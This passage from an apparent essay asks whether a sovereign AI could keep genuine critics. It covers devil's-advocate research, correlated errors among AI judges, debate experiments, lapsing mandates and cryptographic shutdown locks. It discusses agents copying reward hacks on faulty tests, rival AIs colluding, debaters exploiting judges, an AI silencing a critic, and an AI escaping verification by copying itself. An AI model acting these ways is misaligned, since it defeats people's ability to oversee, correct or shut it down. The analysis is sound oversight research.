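The punishments also made officials' silence harder to interpret. Suppose 60 out of 100 officials who saw a disaster would have reported it before the campaign, but only 5 would afterward. An official's silence would once have been some evidence that things were going well, but after the campaign it would be almost none. When famine began two years later, many officials were reporting plentiful harvests. Fear of another purge was probably one reason, though they also had targets to meet and wanted promotions.

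### Disagreement as an assigned role

An authority could try to avoid these problems by making criticism somebody's job. Committees that worry about agreeing too easily sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever they favour. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant read a legal case, favoured low compensation, and learned that two other members of her group agreed. The other members' messages were preprogrammed. In one condition a third member, person B, agreed too. In the others B argued for high compensation, either because that was B's real opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

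Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and noted whether each was the participant's own or paraphrased from what she had read. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas a sincere dissenter was better at making them consider the case from different directions.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one believed what she was arguing, knew that another believed the opposite, and did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

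Even an advocate who believed her own case did worse, though the group knew her opinion and could hear her reasons, so insincerity cannot fully explain the result. The assignment itself seems to have mattered. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that facing someone who truly disagrees stimulates people's own thinking, and that they cannot argue in the same way with someone playing a role. A devil's advocate will not change her mind however good the reply, so people have less reason to work out a good one. She also has permission to disagree, whereas a sincere dissenter's willingness to risk annoying everyone suggests that she thinks the matter is important.

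An assigned objection also carries less information than a sincere one. Suppose a sincere critic objects to 60 per cent of bad proposals and 20 per cent of good ones. Her objection is three times as likely when a proposal is bad as when it is good, so it warns even residents who cannot follow her reasons. An advocate whose job is to object to everything objects to good and bad proposals alike, so residents can learn only from the advocate's arguments.

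Other research has similar results but is more favorable to devil's advocates. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found that groups searched for information in a less one-sided way when their members really disagreed, and that a devil's advocate had a weaker effect. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that decisions tended to be better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. These experiments were mostly short exercises with little at stake, so they provide little evidence about an advocate who spends years in the role and may come to believe in it.

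More effort in arguing the other side may also help. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist about an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong and then defend the paper under questioning. She called this close to authentic dissent. Sincerity should matter even less when listeners can check the evidence. That may be why AI systems helped judges find the right answer even though they were assigned to argue opposite sides of a question.

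### Who protects the rival

ZDF and Attlee could still criticize the government while receiving public money. A publicly funded rival's independence depends on whether the people who control the money can withhold it in response to criticism. Besley and Prat found that rulers stayed in office longer where the state owned much of the press, but state ownership usually comes with control over appointments and budgets, and German law tries to separate ownership from that control.

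Five hand-picked cases cannot prove what makes a rival independent. Britain and Germany have free elections, honest courts and a private press, any of which might have produced strong critics without help from the state. Still, in both countries someone outside the government's control could defend the rival, while China's invited critics had nobody to appeal to. Two German state governments took ZDF's rules to court, and British voters could put the Leader of the Opposition in office.

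Institutions that protect a ruler's rivals need protection themselves. The German state created the Constitutional Court and pays its judges, but electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority in one of the two houses of parliament, so rival parties normally have to agree on the choice. Judges serve a single term of 12 years. The constitution has fixed that term since December 2024, so an ordinary majority cannot change it. The court still has no troops, and governments obey it partly because voters, other parties and other states could make trouble for a government that refused.

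None of these bodies has the final say over all the others. A sovereign AI could copy the one-third cap, the fixed terms and the fee commission, and might sincerely mean to respect them. But if it later dismissed the residents' advocate for being too persuasive, there would be no state like Rhineland-Palatinate to sue it and no court it had to obey.

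## Designs for rival voices under a sovereign AI

A sovereign AI that tried to supply its own critics would face a dilemma. If the residents' advocate could stop it from closing the local court, the AI would no longer have the final say. If she couldn't, her objections might have no effect. Premise 5 assumes that these are the only two possibilities.

But someone who can't stop an authority may still be able to change what the public thinks of it. Many governments have the only army in the country and still leave most newspapers to other people. A sovereign AI might likewise keep sole control of force while letting others influence public opinion. Suppose it has promised to abide by residents' votes on whether to close their local court, and keeps its promises. An advocate with no power over the AI could still talk to the residents, and if support for closing the court then fell from 92 per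 cent to 45, the court would stay open.

This would do more to make approval useful as evidence than to make it count as permission. The AI can learn something about its proposals from votes that a good critic can swing, even if it could have silenced her. But by the condition drawn from Ingham, those votes don't give it permission if it could silence her tomorrow and win any vote the day after. This would not apply if silencing her turned the residents against it for good.

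At least five designs might give critics this kind of influence, and the five tests of a genuine rival show where each is weak.

### Separately built AIs

Several organisations could each build an AI that answers to a different group. One might work for people who use the court, another for its judges and a third for a neighbouring town. These critics could match the sovereign's speed and perhaps its ability, if the sovereign allowed their makers enough computing power. How much they would add depends on whether they make different mistakes.

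Suppose n sources make errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the sources' answers is then only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
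| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Three sources with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.6.

Present-day models are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Human annotators share errors too, but less, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

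Having different makers helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. By the formula, ten judges from the same family would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and ten from different families about 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors.

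The overlap may also grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. (This is a rate of agreement, so it can't replace r in the formula.) More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, and also that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other models are then less likely to catch the ones that remain.

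Critics can also be alike in which issues they think to raise. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) asked dozens of models open-ended questions and found that different models' answers had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) replied that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question, and that nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be. It also showed that changing the instructions makes answers more varied. Still, when it asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. If AI critics of the court were this alike, most might discuss waiting times and few might ask whether residents should elect the judges.

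An authority that wanted useful critics would therefore choose them for their differences as well as their ability. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) replaced one or two of the most accurate models in small panels with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32. The panels became more varied and slightly more accurate, because the strong models had mostly made the same judgments.

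AIs that start out different can also pick up one another's habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which over 20,000 AI agents wrote programs. One test of each program was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In another, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them on record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

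This creates a problem for rival AIs, which have to read one another's work to criticise it. But honest agents could influence the others too. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks involved programming, and some of the copying may have happened because the cheat showed agents a method that worked, so the results are less informative about whether an AI would copy another's slanted account of a court.

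### Whether rival AIs would stay rivals

AIs with different goals might prefer a deal to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that fighting destroys things both sides want, so both would usually prefer some bargain. If two equally strong AIs controlled 100 units of resources between them and a war would destroy 20, each could expect 40 from fighting and 50 from an even split. Fearon thought states fight anyway mainly because they hide their strength and cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

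AIs might overcome both obstacles by inspecting each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in "Program Equilibrium" (2004) that programs that can read each other's code before acting can safely cooperate where players who cannot would betray each other. For instance, each program can be written to cooperate only if the other's code is identical to its own. Powerful AIs might go further and build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. That would spare people a war between the AIs but leave a single authority with no rivals.

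Critics who only argue can make deals too. Suppose one AI values winning the argument about the court at 10 and the one about a school at 4, while its rival values them at 4 and 10. If they contest both questions and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 7. If each instead keeps quiet about the question it cares less about, both get 10. The residents then hear only one side of each question, and they may take a known critic's silence as a sign that there is nothing to object to.

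If each critic argued about only one question, it would have nothing to trade. Adding critics would also help because, as Besley and Prat argued, the last one to hold out could expose the rest. But both remedies need somebody to set the critics' tasks and notice when they collude, and under a sovereign AI that would probably be the sovereign.

### One system arguing both sides

A design that needs fewer resources is AI debate between two copies of the sovereign. One argues for closing the court and the other for keeping it, and the residents decide. One clear advantage over other designs is that the two sides remain equally able however clever the AI becomes.

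Most experiments on debate have used a single model for both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o throughout its COVID-19 experiment. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen side lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Among people with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions, and debate did so in 8.6 per cent.

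*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, on technologies that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is still not much better than guessing between two answers. A single adviser again made no significant difference. Groups of people whose weighted votes decided the answer reached 65.3 per cent. Judges' answers to related questions that the debate had not covered did not improve significantly. Weaker AI models gained much less from judging debates than people did, so the residents could not simply leave the judging to a small AI they trusted.

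Equal ability does not ensure that the better case wins. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric meant to exploit common biases. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only the debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. If both sides used such rhetoric, the effects might cancel out, but the residents would learn less from the debate.

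Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved mathematical problems and a weaker AI judged its answers. When the model trained alone, it soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic to point out errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 50–150 words. The limit worked, though they admit it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. Whoever sets such rules for a debate about the court has considerable influence over who wins.

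Arguments that are too large to check pose a harder problem. One debater can divide an easy question into many difficult smaller claims, at least one of them false, and its opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it. For example, the case for closing the court might rest on 1,000 calculations that each take a week to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent instead estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and that the first debater then choose an estimate to challenge. In theory, an honest opponent can then defeat any incorrect argument, but the method is only sure to be useful for correct arguments that also meet a condition the paper calls stability.

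Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures this gap in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one lost. The paper estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time against an AI with that lead, and less often against stronger systems.

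Two copies of one AI would also have the same blind spots, so a debate between them could not reveal what the AI has missed. If the sovereign had overlooked that people behave better towards neighbours who may one day judge them, neither copy would mention it. The debate would still be very useful, because it could show the residents the best case on each side based on what the AI already knows.

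### Institutions with their own AI

The political scientist Allison Stanger argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". She is writing about AI companies, and her main example is Facebook's Oversight Board. Facebook created the board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post, and the board eventually received over 200 million dollars. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that any company that sets up a body to supervise it still controls what that body may do and how long it lasts.

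Stanger proposes that public libraries and other civic institutions run their own small AIs. A historical society's AI might answer questions about old deeds and newspapers, cite the folder each answer came from, and pass readers' corrections back to the archive. It would have limited computing power and a three-year charter that would lapse unless the society's board renewed it. She would not put universities in charge, because they depend on AI companies for computing power. She estimates that a full American network would cost 50 to 75 billion dollars over five years, or about 2 per cent of what the industry now spends on infrastructure.

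Her claim about founders is probably too strong. Britain's governing parties voted to pay the Leader of the Opposition, and German politicians founded ZDF. These founders held power, but their rules lasted because others could later defend them. Facebook's board had no such defenders. But an independent founder would matter more under a sovereign AI, because nobody could defend the rules afterwards. People would have to set up these institutions before the AI took power.

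Libraries could pass the test of independent judgment if they collected their own facts. A library that had surveyed residents before the year of advice could show how far opinion had moved, and one that timed court cases in several towns could check the AI's figures. Neither task requires superintelligence, but the libraries would be much weaker at arguing about why the waiting times differed or what a new kind of court would do.

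The libraries would also be less independent than they seemed if their AIs all relied on the same model. With a correlation of 0.6 between them, the AIs of 9,000 libraries would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent sources, roughly the same as the AIs of 100 libraries. The libraries would also need chips and electricity, which the sovereign might control.

### A sovereign that keeps quiet

The AI could instead take no position on contested questions. If residents asked how long cases take, it would tell them, but it would not recommend closing the court or choose facts to support a recommendation. This would make human critics stronger relative to the AI, though it would not create a rival. In the model of stubborn sources, even a very weak critic eventually decides what people think if the authority says nothing.

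That is also a danger, because the critic might be a demagogue. The AI's silence could also deprive people of good advice. If the AI would answer 99 per cent of factual questions correctly and the residents 70 per cent, its silence would lead to 29 more mistakes in every 100 decisions. Silence makes more sense on questions of value, such as how much it matters that the judges are neighbours, where the AI may have no better answer than the residents.

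Somebody would have to decide which questions are contested. If the AI did, it could persuade people first and then treat the question as settled, which is the same loophole as in Madison's rule about settled opinions. If it usually warned people about bad ideas, residents might also take its silence about a proposal as a mild recommendation.

A better version would have the AI delay its advice instead of withholding it. Residents could vote before hearing the advice and again afterwards. If 40 per cent wanted to close the court at first and 92 per cent did later, residents would know that the advice had moved opinion by 52 points. They would still not know whether the advice was good, but they could decide that such a large change called for a delay or an outside check. The first vote would become less informative over the years, as earlier advice shaped more of what residents already believed.

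### A mandate that lapses

Most of these designs leave the AI in power unless somebody removes it. A mandate with an end date would require the AI to stop governing unless people renewed its authority. Rost includes compulsory renewal in the limited arrangement he examines, and compares it with the early Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Romans gave a dictator full power for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after dealing with a military crisis in 16 days.

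Rost notes that this worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. Julius Caesar's army made it safer for him to refuse. The Senate made him dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later, so every extension was formally legal.

A sovereign AI might also win renewal every time without breaking any rule. It could campaign for itself, though a period of silence before the vote would help with that. Residents' dependence on the AI is a harder problem. Suppose a resident rates the AI's rule 40 out of 100, but expects to rate life only 10 if it suddenly stopped running the hospitals and power stations. She will vote to renew it, but her vote will show only that she prefers its rule to a sudden shutdown.

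Renewal would be a real choice only if people had a replacement ready to take over. They might run essential services themselves for a month each year as practice, or keep an older AI in working order. Both would be expensive, and the expense would look more wasteful the longer the sovereign AI ruled well.

### Promises that only the promiser can enforce

| Design | Independent control | Own judgment | Access to the audience | Comparable strength | Consequences |
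|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately built AIs | While the sovereign allows it | Partly | If people consult them | Possibly | If the sovereign obeys votes |
| Two copies in debate | No | No | If people pay attention | Yes | If the sovereign obeys votes |
| Institutions with their own AI | While the sovereign allows it | Mostly, if they collect their own facts | Partly | Only on what they can measure | If the sovereign obeys votes |
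| A quiet sovereign | It creates no rival | Residents rely on their own | It leaves room for others | It makes human critics relatively stronger | If the sovereign obeys votes |
| A mandate that lapses | It creates no rival | Depends on who advises the voters | Every voter takes part | Depends on a ready replacement | If the sovereign steps down |

Combining the designs could offset some of their weaknesses. Libraries could measure the court's performance, two copies of the AI could debate what the figures meant, and the AI could keep quiet before each renewal vote. But no combination would remove the conditions in the first and last columns, which depend on the sovereign keeping its promises.

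Thomas Hobbes thought such promises were logically worthless. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that a sovereign is not subject to its own laws, since it can repeal any that trouble it. He reasoned that anyone bound only to himself is not bound, because "he that can bind, can release". AI companies are already in this position on a smaller scale. *Building Political Superintelligence* points out that a company that publishes a constitution for its AI also interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it the next day.

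In "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained how rulers can be limited. He described a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can safely wrong one group if the other stands by, but will fall if both resist. Suppose a group loses 1 by resisting and 3 by being wronged. The wronged group loses 3 if it does nothing, 4 if it resists alone, and only 1 if the other group joins in. It should therefore resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will join. Weingast thought a constitution helps by publicly defining what counts as a breach, so that each group can expect the other to react.

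Limits of this kind can also benefit the ruler. Weingast and the economist Douglass North argued in 1989 that England's revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises to repay its debts believable, because Parliament could now punish a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. The government borrowed partly to pay for an expensive war with France, but lenders still had to be willing to provide the money.

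A sovereign AI would need neither loans nor soldiers, so its subjects would have much less to withhold, but they could still withhold honest opinions. An AI that wanted to know what people thought of its proposals would have a reason to make criticism safe and to convince people that it was safe, since people who feared being punished for speaking, as critics were after the Hundred Flowers campaign, would tell it nothing useful. This reason applies only to an AI that already cares what people think.

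*Building Political Superintelligence* suggests that an AI company could agree to let outsiders halt its work on condition that its competitors did the same. If one company broke the agreement, the others could withdraw. This works only while there are competitors, so the agreement would have to limit AI developers before any of their systems became a sovereign.

Software might allow a kind of binding that Hobbes did not consider. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to divide a secret among 100 holders so that any 60 can recover it, while fewer than 60 learn nothing. If the computers that run the AI shut down every year unless at least 60 of 100 towns contributed their shares, the AI would be bound to the towns as well as to itself, and could not release itself by changing its mind.

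Outsiders would need to know that the computers worked this way. Stanger notes that Apple's Private Cloud Compute service already lets people verify what software its machines are running. But such checks cover only the machines that people know about, and a superintelligence might copy itself to others or design new ones. The checks can show that a program has not changed, but not that it is free of manipulation, because nobody has an exact definition of manipulation to test it against. The AI could also persuade 60 towns to give up their shares. If rival AIs could prove what their code will do, they could more easily make deals with one another as well as promises to the public.

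If the arrangement worked, the towns would have the final say. The world might still be a singleton, since Bostrom's definition includes a democratic world republic, but the AI would work for that republic and no longer be sovereign over it. If the AI could get round the locks, the towns would be relying on its promise, as they were before the locks were installed.
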